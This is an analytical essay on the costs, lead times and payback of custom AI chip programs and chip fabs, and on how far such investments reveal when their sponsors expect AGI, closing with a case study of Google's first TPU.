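# Custom AI Chip Programs and Chip Factory Plans as Evidence of When Companies Expect AGI

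## What custom chips and chip factories cost, and when they pay back

A custom accelerator is an AI chip that a company designs for its own use, as an alternative to the chips Nvidia sells to everyone. Google, Amazon and Meta run custom chip programs. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have begun or plan their own, and two groups led by the heads of AI companies have proposed building fabs, the factories that make chips. A chip program that starts from nothing needs three years or more to earn back its cost, and a fab needs roughly six to ten. Yet some of the people paying for these projects say in public that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats human experts at nearly all mental work, is one to five years away. They may not quite believe their own dates, or the investments may make sense even if the dates are right. Judging the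 second explanation requires knowing what chips and fabs cost and when they earn the money back.

### Who does what

Several companies share the work of making an AI chip. The designer, which may be Nvidia or a cloud company such as Google, decides which calculations the chip should do quickly and describes the circuits in code. A design partner turns that description into a physical layout and usually adds ready-made circuits for moving data on and off the chip, which few customers could build well themselves. Broadcom, the best-known partner, helps design Google's chips. The Next Web (2026) reported that by April 2026 Broadcom was also working with OpenAI and another customer it would not name. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Broadcom also provides the networking and optical links for the racks that hold the chips.

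A foundry then manufactures the design. For most leading AI chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. Other firms, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the memory in stacks that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Joining the processor and memory into one component is a separate step called packaging, which is one of the worst bottlenecks in the supply chain. On its July results call, TSMC (2026) said its packaging capacity was so short that it was holding back customers' growth.

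A company that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own still has to compete for the foundry capacity, packaging lines and memory that Nvidia's chips need, and it has to reserve all of them well in advance.

### From specification to volume production

The work starts with a specification of what arithmetic the chip should do, how much memory it needs, and how thousands of chips will exchange data. Some of this is guesswork, since the AI models the chip will run do not exist yet. Engineers then write the circuit design and verify it, which means showing by simulation that it works as intended before anyone pays to manufacture it. Verification takes up to 70% of the effort in a chip project, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meanwhile, the design partner places the transistors and routes the wires between them.

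Tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to be manufactured, costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months unless the customer pays for faster service, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. The chips that come back may not work, as Data Center Dynamics warned about OpenAI's design. If they don't, the designer has to find the fault, tape out again and wait through another manufacturing cycle. If they work, engineers test them in servers, correct what they can in software and start volume production, which builds up over several quarters.

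In January 2026, an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, whether customers might defect to Intel. Wei said a customer needs two to three years to master a new manufacturing process and prepare a product for it, then one to two more to ramp up production (TSMC, 2026). He had an obvious interest in making a switch sound slow, and a company on its third or fourth chip can reuse a lot of earlier work. OpenAI reports that its first chip with Broadcom took only nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record, but that count leaves out the test chips and the production ramp. A capable newcomer might plausibly spend one to two years on specification, design and verification, wait six months for the first chips to come back, and spend six to twelve months on testing and early production. The first-benefit date, when the program first delivers usable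 chips in quantity, would then fall two to three and a half years after the decision to start. Each failed tape-out adds half a year or more.

Software development continues alongside all this and never really finishes. Programmers have to write a compiler, which translates an AI model into instructions for the chip, as well as libraries and debugging tools. Then they have to adapt the company's models to run on the new chip. Nvidia's customers get most of this software with the hardware.

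The one-time design cost, which the industry calls non-recurring engineering cost, is everything a company spends before it has a chip to sell. It doesn't depend on how many chips the company then makes. Industry sources in The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) put it at roughly half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* cites a Reuters figure of up to $500 million for a single version, which supporting software and hardware could double.

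Estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) are in the same range. IBS estimates that designing a fairly large chip on a 2nm process costs $725 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The "2nm" label refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer. Software accounts for $314 million and verification (checking the design) for $154 million, together about two-thirds of the total. Earlier IBS estimates, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*, were $222 million at 7nm, $436 million at 5nm and $650 million at 3nm.

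SemiAnalysis considers the widely published estimates far too high. It reports working with several startups that produced 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out, which is between a quarter and a third of the IBS figure for the same process. But a company that plans to run its main product on a new chip can't make do with limited software at first, as a startup can. For a large AI company, $500 million to $1 billion seems a fair range, though it is on the high side if SemiAnalysis is right.

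### Building a fab

A leading-edge fab costs roughly thirty to fifty times as much as a chip design. Building one starts with land and permits. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says a site needs a large plot free of earthquakes, reliable water and power, skilled workers, transport, and room nearby for suppliers. According to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, state and local governments issue most environmental permits in the United States, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues fewer than 5%.

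A new fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility itself, with its shell and clean room, according to figures from the fab builder Exyte published in Semiconductor Digest. Air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water systems make up close to two-thirds of the building's cost, according to Quartz. Most of the remaining budget goes to production tools, and a big clean room holds about 2,000 of them. After the tools are installed, many of the chips on each wafer fail at first, and engineers spend a year or more tracing the causes and raising the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

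SemiMedia's *IBS* (2023) puts the cost of a 2nm fab that can process 50,000 wafers a month at $28 billion, and a 3nm fab of the same size at $20 billion. TSMC's actual spending in Arizona is similar, at $65 billion for the first three fabs, or nearly $22 billion each, according to Focus Taiwan. By July 2026, TSMC planned to spend a total of $265 billion on the Arizona site, including more fabs and packaging plants. Older figures still circulate and can mislead. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* puts a typical fab at about $10 billion, less than half the current cost of a leading-edge one.

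In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gives analysts his usual estimate that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Historical CSET data cited by TrendForce show a slightly shorter build time. Across 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020, the average time from groundbreaking to production was 682 days, with averages of 736 in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. But the sample includes older, much simpler factories, and the average leaves out the time needed to get permits and to reach full output.

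TSMC's second Arizona fab should take at least a year and a half to go from finished building to volume production, even though TSMC is the world's most experienced foundry, already runs the process in Taiwan, and is slightly ahead of schedule. The building was complete by January 2026, with tools due to arrive during the year. Volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese report on TSMC's October call.

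Official US figures support this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 40 subsidized chip projects in GAO (2025). Although some are expansions or modernizations, or make materials rather than chips, the companies expected to finish only 15 by the end of 2027 and 27 by the end of 2028. GAO lists the last one to finish in 2033.

Money spent on chip factories today therefore increases chip output toward the end of the decade. When TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at $52 billion to $56 billion, Wei told investors it would add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027, and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has since raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

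A newcomer faces a longer wait because it also needs a process, the thousands of exact recipes for turning a blank wafer into working circuits. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach volume production. Analysts have asked Wei more than once about Terafab, the factory planned by SpaceX and Tesla, and Wei has replied that there are no shortcuts. A newcomer could save some of those years by licensing a process or partnering with an established foundry, but it would have to share the profit.

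Companies planning an American chip factory had a good reason to start construction in 2026, regardless of their AI forecasts. The United States gives a 35% tax credit for investment in chip factories, but only for projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The credit could be worth up to $9.8 billion on a $28 billion factory.

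### Why a large buyer designs its own chip

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, so of every $100 a customer pays, about $25 covers the chip, memory, packaging and other hardware. The company expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would still be very high for a maker of physical goods.

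A buyer that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's profit, the largest layer of profit in the price, but it doesn't save Nvidia's whole margin. Part of that margin pays for design work and software, which the buyer now has to fund itself. Broadcom also charges for its share of the work, and TSMC earns a gross margin of about 66% whoever the customer is.

Supply is another reason for a company to design its own chip. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, a rough indication of how much of the industry's future output it has reserved. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia gets whatever Nvidia allocates to it. With its own design, it can deal directly with TSMC and the memory makers, and Wei insists that TSMC does not favor some customers over others. A credible in-house chip also helps a company negotiate with Nvidia, even if it never makes many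 of them.

The last motive is to fit the chip to the company's own work. Nvidia's chips have to serve customers from weather forecasters to AI labs. A company that knows it will mostly use its chips for a task like answering chatbot queries or ranking advertisements can leave out circuits it would rarely use and use the space for memory or data links. The gain depends on how well the designers guessed the chip's workload two or three years in advance.

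None of this depends on when a buyer expects AGI. A buyer expecting it in 2028 would face the same Nvidia prices and the same shortage as one expecting it in 2050.

### A break-even calculation

The number of chips needed to recover a design is the one-time design cost divided by the saving on each chip:

N = F / s

Companies do not publish how much they save per chip by using their own designs, so estimating the break-even point requires assumptions. Suppose an Nvidia accelerator costs a large buyer $50,000, including its share of the rack and networking. At a gross margin of 74.8%, about $37,400 of that is Nvidia's margin. If the buyer's own chip does the same work and lets the buyer keep a little over a quarter of that margin, the buyer saves $10,000 per chip. A $500 million design then breaks even at 50,000 chips, and a $1 billion design at 100,000.

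For comparison, Nvidia's sales to hyperscale customers, its term for the largest cloud and internet companies, were $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, or about $240 billion at an annual rate. At $50,000 each, that is 4.8 million accelerators a year. An even split among five buyers, which is crude but good enough here, gives each 960,000 a year.

| One-time design cost | Saving per chip | Chips to break even | Share of one large buyer's yearly volume |
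|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| $1 billion | $10,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| $1 billion | $2,500 | 400,000 | 42% |

Even in the last row, where the saving is only 5% of Nvidia's price, the design pays for itself if it replaces five months of purchases. A company that buys 20,000 accelerators a year would need five years to reach the break-even volume of 100,000 chips, and by then the design would be long out of date. Few companies have custom chip programs because few buy enough accelerators to recover the design cost in time.

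Weaker performance and failed programs could spoil this arithmetic even for a large buyer. If a custom chip costs 30% less than the chip it replaces but does 20% less work, the saving for a given amount of computing is 12.5%. If only half of all designs reach volume production, the savings from each successful chip must also cover the cost of a failed one, so the break-even number doubles. Neither problem changes the result much for a company that needs close to a million accelerators a year.

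### Two ways to count payback

A company can count payback from the day it commits the money or from the day production starts, and for a custom chip the two figures can be very different. Suppose the $1 billion design saves $10,000 a chip and the company makes 200,000 chips in the first year. Payback takes six months from the start of production. If the program took three years to reach production, payback takes three and a half years from commitment, nearly all of it lead time. Doubling the design cost would add only six months, about as much as a single failed tape-out adds.

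Payback for a fab depends much more on the years after it opens. IBS puts a 2nm wafer at $30,000. If that is the selling price, a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month takes in $18 billion a year at full output. If half of that remains after materials, labor, power and engineering, before any charge for the fab itself, the $28 billion investment takes a little over three years of full production to recover. Construction and ramp add three to five years, so payback comes six to eight years after commitment. A less experienced operator that kept only a quarter of its revenue would need about six years of full production, putting payback nine to eleven years after commitment. The tax credit, if the whole investment qualified, would take one year off the first case and two off the second. These estimates ignore interest, which would lengthen payback, and income during the ramp, which would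 shorten it.

Company accounts also show how long owners expect to use their equipment, because depreciation spreads an asset's price over those years. Alphabet and Microsoft have used six years for servers. Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years at the start of 2025, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. TSMC seems to use about five years for fab tools, judging by an analyst on its April call who expected some of the equipment that began making 3nm chips in late 2022 to be fully depreciated by 2027. Companies depreciate buildings over much longer periods, up to 40 years at Amazon.

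AI servers and chipmaking tools are depreciated over similar periods, but the tools can keep bringing in revenue after that. TSMC's 7nm and 5nm processes went into volume production in 2018 and 2020, and together they still brought in 38% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts in April that margins are generally very high once the equipment is paid off. By contrast, a company will probably order a given custom chip design for only about two years, until the next one is ready. It has to recover the design cost from those orders, even though the servers may run for five or six years.

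## How far a payback period can reveal an expected date for AGI

A company that starts building a fab in 2026 will probably not earn its money back before 2032. If its chief executive also says that AGI will arrive in 2028, one could infer that the executive does not believe it. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference, which treats what people pay for as better evidence of their expectations than what they say. Here it depends on three assumptions: that the sponsor (the company or person paying) knows enough about AI for its expectations to be worth inferring, that it wants the project to earn back its cost, and that it would lose money if AGI came before the payback date.

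Most of the sponsors are well informed, since they train or host leading AI models and see results before the public does. They also want to make money, but a project can be worthwhile even if it doesn't earn back its own cost. For example, a customer that accounted for a fifth of Nvidia's sales to hyperscale customers would spend about $48 billion a year. If having its own chip design persuaded Nvidia to cut its prices by about 2%, that customer would recover the design's $1 billion cost in about a year.

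The assumption that AGI would turn the project into a loss is much weaker, and most of the inference depends on it. A fab would keep working after AGI arrives, so its owner would lose money only if chips became less valuable or someone else took the profit. Two people who expect AGI on the same date can disagree completely about whether either would happen.

### A small model

The following illustrative model uses round numbers that roughly match the costs and lead times of real projects. A project costs C today and, after a delay of L years, yields a benefit of b a year for T years. The sponsor discounts future money at a yearly rate r. AGI has a constant chance of arriving, at a rate of λ per year, which puts the median arrival date 0.69/λ years away. The value after arrival, m, is the share of the normal yearly benefit that the project still yields to its owner once AGI exists. If m =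 0, the project becomes worthless when AGI arrives, and if m = 1, the benefit stays the same.

The chance that AGI has not arrived by year t is e^(−λt). Until it arrives, the owner collects b a year, and afterwards m times b. Adding up the discounted benefits gives:

V(λ) = b · e^(−kL) · (1 − e^(−kT)) / k, where k = r + λ

Worth of the project = m · V(0) + (1 − m) · V(λ) − C

V(λ) is the expected present value of the benefits that come before AGI, and V(0) is the present value of all the benefits if AGI never comes. The AGI rate, λ, enters the formula only as an addition to the discount rate. For a sponsor who expects to get nothing after AGI, a 5% yearly chance of AGI therefore lowers the value as much as raising the discount rate by five percentage points.

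Suppose a chip program costs $1 billion and saves $2 billion a year for four years, starting two years from now. At a discount rate of 10%, the savings are worth $5.4 billion if AGI never comes. If the chips become worthless when AGI arrives, the program breaks even with a median AGI date about 1.5 years away, six months before the first chips are ready. This is possible because that median still leaves a 39% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of year two, and the savings in those cases are large enough to make up for the losses in the others. With less generous inputs of three years of delay and only two years of savings, the break-even median is 2.8 years, which is still before the first chips are ready.

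A fab has a much smaller financial margin. Suppose it costs $20 billion and brings in $6 billion a year for ten years, starting in year four. Without AGI, that income is worth $25.4 billion today. If the fab becomes worthless when AGI arrives, the median AGI date must be about 23 years away for it to break even. If it keeps half its value, the date must be about 10 years away. If m, the share of value it keeps, exceeds about 0.79, the fab is profitable whatever the date.

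The same formula can run backwards. For a given AGI date, it gives the lowest m at which the project breaks even:

| Median AGI date | Lowest m for the chip program | Lowest m for the fab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 2 years away | 0 | 0.77 |
| 5 years away | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 years away | 0 | 0.49 |
| 20 years away | 0 | 0.12 |

A large buyer's chip program reveals almost nothing about when the buyer expects AGI, because the program pays off under nearly any belief about AGI. A fab is a better test, but the required m is almost the same whether AGI is one year away or five. The sponsor's expected date, whether 2027 or 2031, therefore matters less than how much the sponsor thinks a fab would be worth after AGI.

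The fab result also depends on the cost of capital and on subsidies. The fab's internal rate of return is about 13%, so at a 10% discount rate it breaks even with only a 3% yearly chance of AGI. A sponsor that can raise money at 8% would break even with a median AGI date 14 years away. The 35% American tax credit has a larger effect. If it is treated as an immediate saving on the whole cost, the break-even median falls from 23 years to about 8, and the fab is profitable whenever AGI arrives if m is above 0.51. An observer who overlooked the credit could wrongly infer that the sponsor expects AGI to be decades away.

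When m is above 1, the inference reverses, and a sponsor has more reason to build the sooner it expects AGI. If AGI doubles the fab's yearly benefit, the fab is worth $11.6 billion after costs with a median AGI date 20 years away, and $28.6 billion with a median 2 years away. If the fab also looked like a poor investment without AGI, building it would be evidence that the sponsor expects AGI soon.

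### What chips would be worth after AGI

AGI would run on chips, and if a rack of accelerators can do the work of expert employees, its owner can charge a price related to their salaries, which could be far more than the rack earns today. New fabs would still need buildings, tools and a long effort to raise yields, even if AI sped up each step, so companies that already owned fabs would hold a scarce asset for some years.

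But AGI might also find algorithms that need far fewer chips, or design better chips within weeks. Governments might take control of chip production, or the owner might lose out to a rival with better models. In the worst case, AGI ends in a catastrophe and m is zero for everyone.

These risks weigh more on a chip design than on a fab. AGI should be good at producing designs, since they are information, and today's designs fit today's AI models. A fab is a physical plant that can make whatever design comes next, as long as its equipment suits that design. So the fab, which needs a high m to recover its cost, is also more likely to have one, although its suppliers of tools and materials could raise their prices and take part of the gain.

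Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, build a high value after arrival into their account of AI spending. In their model, a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector and leaves the existing equipment intact, so each machine suddenly earns more. The possibility of a boom makes equipment more attractive before the boom arrives, by a factor they call the boom option value:

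Ω = (1 − p) + p · e^((1−α)ξ)

Here p is the yearly chance of a boom, e^ξ is the multiple by which productivity jumps, and α is the weight of capital in production. With a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump and, for illustration, an α of one third, Ω is about 1.47. A firm facing those odds would want about 78% more equipment than a firm that saw no chance of a boom, if it could install it without delay. But Wachter and Wachter assume that old equipment stays useful in the boom, which a sponsor who fears obsolescence would reject.

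Companies have a further reason to own assets when AGI arrives, even assets with a mediocre return. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over paid work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the AI is invented, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand and accept lower productive returns on capital to do so. The model covers households, but a company that expected chip owners to control AI labor could reason the same way and build a fab that loses money by ordinary accounting.

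### Waiting, hedging and small bets

The model assumes that the sponsor decides once and pays everything at the start. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is largely about why that describes big investments poorly. When a company can't get its money back and expects to learn more soon, being able to wait has value. Investing now gives that up, so the project is worth starting only if it is expected to do better than break even.

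This makes a full commitment to a fab stronger evidence than the simple model suggests, and a first installment much weaker evidence. Suppose a sponsor sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within two years and make a fab worthless, and otherwise expects no AGI during the fab's life. Committing $20 billion today loses $7.3 billion on average. If the sponsor can instead spend $1 billion on land, permits and design, then decide in two years whether to spend the other $19 billion, the plan gains $1.6 billion on average, because the sponsor goes ahead only if AGI hasn't arrived. A sponsor can therefore announce the whole fab and spend the first $1 billion while still seeing a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

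Hedging has a similar effect, because few people expect AGI on a single date and a project can be insurance against AGI arriving late. A sponsor 80% sure that AGI would arrive before the chip program's first chips and make them worthless would still profit on average, because a 20% chance of $5.4 billion is worth more than the $1 billion cost. Under the same assumptions, a fab sponsor would need to be 79% sure that AGI would not arrive during the full fourteen years to profit on average.

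The break-even date also depends on how the sponsor's uncertainty is spread over time. If AGI makes the fab worthless, a sponsor certain of the arrival date breaks even when that date is about 11 years away. A sponsor who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year breaks even when the median arrival date is 23 years away, because the risk begins immediately. An executive who expects AGI "around 2035" could hold either belief, and executives seldom explain which.

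Some of these projects are also small relative to their sponsors' capital spending. Wachter and Wachter give forecasts for 2026 of $200 billion for Amazon, $180 billion for Alphabet and $135 billion for Meta. A $1 billion chip design is less than 1% of any of these budgets, and a $20 billion fab, spread over four years, would take 2.5% to 4% of one each year. A company might fund such a project without considering what it implies about AGI.

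Finally, a company is made up of people with different expectations. The chief executive gives the interviews, engineers propose the chip, the finance department checks the return, and a board that may consider AGI decades away approves the budget. Outside investment makes the company's expectations even harder to infer. If investors paid three quarters of the fab's cost in return for half its benefits, the sponsor's break-even median at m = 0 would fall from 23 years to about 6. The investors would lose money at a 10% discount rate even if AGI never came, so they would have to accept a return of 8% or less or expect the fab to earn more after AGI. The decision to build would then be better evidence of their expectations than of the sponsor's.

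### Reading AI spending as evidence of belief

Several writers have inferred AI companies' expectations from their actions, though usually from their data centers and products. In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei gave even odds that AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel replied that such work would be worth trillions of dollars, and that anyone who expected it should buy as much computing power as they could get. Anthropic was buying more cautiously, which seemed to Patel to fit an expectation of that kind of value in ten years. Amodei answered that revenue could lag behind the technology and that buying even a year too early could mean bankruptcy.

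Patel's argument is strong because it compares spending on a fab with spending on chips now. Even if a fab would be valuable after AGI, computing power that arrives before AGI might decide which company builds AGI first. A company that expects AGI in two years should therefore fill its data centers before it starts a fab, and one that bought fewer chips to pay for a fab would be showing that it expects AGI later. A company that does both gives much weaker evidence of the date it expects, particularly when a shortage prevents it from buying more chips at a reasonable price.

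Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, draws a similar conclusion from products in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* He was responding to Sora, the video app OpenAI released in autumn 2025. Newport argues that a company expecting its technology to run much of the economy soon would not be trying to sell advertising alongside silly videos. This inference seems too quick, because a company that expects AGI in three years still has to pay for computing power until then, and advertising is one way to do that.

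Wachter and Wachter instead start from the spending and calculate how much more productive the AI sector must become to justify it. The five largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, invested $381 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Assuming that managers maximize value and that the last dollar they invest just breaks even, the plans through 2027 require a 2.7-fold increase in the sector's productivity. With further booms by 2030, US output growth rises by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on the number of booms.

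A payback condition in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) shows why spending on this scale looks like a bet on the near future. Each year's AI revenue has to cover the investment divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the cost of the capital tied up. If all of the $755 billion went on AI, a five-year life and a 10% cost of capital would require about $227 billion in AI revenue a year before running costs. Companies that expected nothing dramatic for twenty years would have trouble explaining this spending.

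Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, points out that the beliefs that would make managers' spending rational may be false, and that managers may overbuild or invest early to keep rivals out of a race that only one company can win. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because they could lose customers and model partnerships by holding back. A company can invest defensively without expecting AGI by a particular date, as long as it believes its competitors will keep spending.

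Total spending therefore suggests that these companies expect AI to become very valuable fairly soon, though rivalry may explain some of it. It doesn't show whether they expect AGI in 2028 or excellent, very profitable software in 2028. Share prices have the same limitation. Todd (2024), in *The market expects AI software to create trillions of dollars of value*, worked back from Nvidia's share price to the AI revenue that investors seemed to expect by 2027. This is an expectation about sales, and AGI is only one of several ways to reach them.

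### What interest rates add

Bond prices offer a second reading, from people who have no chip project to defend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an expectation of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If AI is about to make everyone much richer, people have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If AI is about to kill everyone, they have no reason to save at all. Lenders then have to offer more interest to attract savings. In the simplest textbook version:

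real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth

The multiplier γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as world growth above 30% a year, so even a γ of 1 would imply very high interest rates in those years. The extinction term works like λ in the fab model when m = 0, since both are the yearly chance that later income becomes worthless.

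In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In the paper, they tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds and with forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. They also explained that share prices are a poorer guide because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and because a catastrophe would wipe out those profits.

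A weakness of the argument, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that it treats economic growth as one thing. If AI mainly brought more of what people already buy, they would have little reason to save, but they might save more to afford treatments that added decades of healthy life. Chow and colleagues include new goods among the extensions they consider, but the size of the effect is hard to know in advance.

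*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier. If investors took the releases as a sign that transformative AI was closer, the simple argument predicts that yields should have risen.

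Andrews and Farboodi can't determine what investors expect transformative AI to do, though they conclude that investors take it seriously. Investors may have lowered their estimates of growth, or of the chance of an extreme outcome. Gains from AI may also go to wealthy households that save most of their income and buy safe bonds, or may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Over a longer period, yields can move in the opposite direction. A Reuters columnist wrote in 2026 that long-term yields were rising alongside AI shares, perhaps because bond markets were finally responding to AI investment, though oil-driven inflation was also raising yields. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating how AI affects the level of interest rates.

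Interest rates matter to fab sponsors more for their effect on financing costs than as a forecast of AGI. At a discount rate of 15%, the $20 billion fab loses about $3 billion even if AGI never comes. At that rate, a sponsor expecting AGI very soon would need an m of at least 1.17. If Chow and colleagues are right and investors come to expect AGI soon, fabs will become harder to finance when their sponsors think they are most valuable.

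### The test for each case

Comparing a project with its sponsor's AGI forecast requires four dates. The first is the commitment date, when the sponsor could no longer withdraw cheaply, such as the day it signed a binding order or began construction. A press release usually comes earlier and costs little. The second and third are the first-benefit and payback dates, which follow commitment. The fourth is the date the sponsor was giving for AGI when it committed, in its own words.

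If the stated date falls after payback, there is nothing to explain. If it falls before the first benefit, the whole return depends on what the chips are worth after AGI. In between, the project has recovered some of its cost by the time AGI arrives and needs AGI to leave it enough value to recover the rest. Where the figures are good enough, the value the sponsor must be assuming is:

m = (C − V(λ)) / (V(0) − V(λ))

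The result can be compared with the sponsor's other statements. A sponsor who needs an m of 0.75 and regularly says that the world will never have enough computing power is at least consistent. If the sponsor also predicts that AI will soon make today's chips obsolete, the stated date and the investment are hard to reconcile. A negative result means that the project pays for itself without AGI, so the payback period can't show when the sponsor expects AGI.

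Sponsors' own dates need an outside comparison, such as a recent forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". On November 10, 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. The update defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028.

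A 35–65% chance before 2028, if spread evenly over time, puts the median between nine months and 1.8 years away. With the inputs used above, a chip program started now would need an m between 0 and 0.15, and a fab would need one between 0.77 and 0.79. Someone who accepts the forecast can still reasonably start either project, but the fab's sponsor has to believe that the factory will keep more than three quarters of its value once machines outperform every expert.

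The forecast is much too new to apply to most decisions. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. A sponsor that committed to a fab in August could therefore have shared the best forecasters'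 expectations and still look, by December, as though it had never expected an early date.

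## Google's TPU, begun in 2013 for ordinary services

Google started designing its own AI chips in 2013 because of a forecast about voice search. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had discussed putting special chips in its data centers as early as 2006, but concluded that the few programs able to use them could run almost free on spare servers, and "it's hard to improve on free". In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech with neural networks would force Google to double its data centers, which would have been very expensive with ordinary processors.

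Google set its engineers a target of ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. They designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, finishing in 2015. A newcomer today would probably need at least two years, but the first tensor processing unit (TPU) was a much simpler chip. It handled only inference, running a finished AI model to get answers. Google kept buying GPUs for training, the process that produces the model.

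### What the first TPU did

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 units that each multiply and add once per clock cycle. The weights stay in the grid while data flow across it, and each unit passes its result to a neighbor, which saves the energy of repeatedly fetching numbers from memory. The units use 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

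Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using in the same data centers. They ran six Google AI programs that represented 95% of the company's inference demand, including part of its translation system and RankBrain, which is part of Google Search. On an average weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel chip and 15 times as fast as the GPU. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server.

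Much of the TPU's advantage came from a limit on response time. The developers of one program needed 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU had to run at 37% of its maximum speed, while the TPU could run at 80%.

The comparison somewhat favors the TPU. Google's own staff ran the comparison, left out a newer Nvidia design because its memory lacked error correction, and switched off a mode that lets the K80 run faster for short periods. They couldn't publish what Google paid for any of the chips, so they used electricity as a stand-in for cost. Even so, the TPU's fifteenfold lead is large enough that it would still be ahead after a large correction.

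The rushed schedule limited the TPU's speed and energy efficiency. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the kind of memory the K80 used would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. The engineers also had no time to add many energy-saving features, so a TPU with a tenth of its full workload still drew 88% of its full power. Demand for TPUs came mostly from services with users waiting for an answer, although some of the engineers' colleagues had expected large batches of jobs that could wait, such as processing stored images. Networks of the type common in image recognition made up only about 5% of the load.

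The chip was probably still a good investment. Jouppi and colleagues don't give its design cost, but Google used a 28nm process, much older than the 7nm process for which IBS estimates a design cost of $222 million. If the first TPU cost less than that to design and saved Google from building even a small part of a second set of data centers, it probably paid for itself by about 2017.

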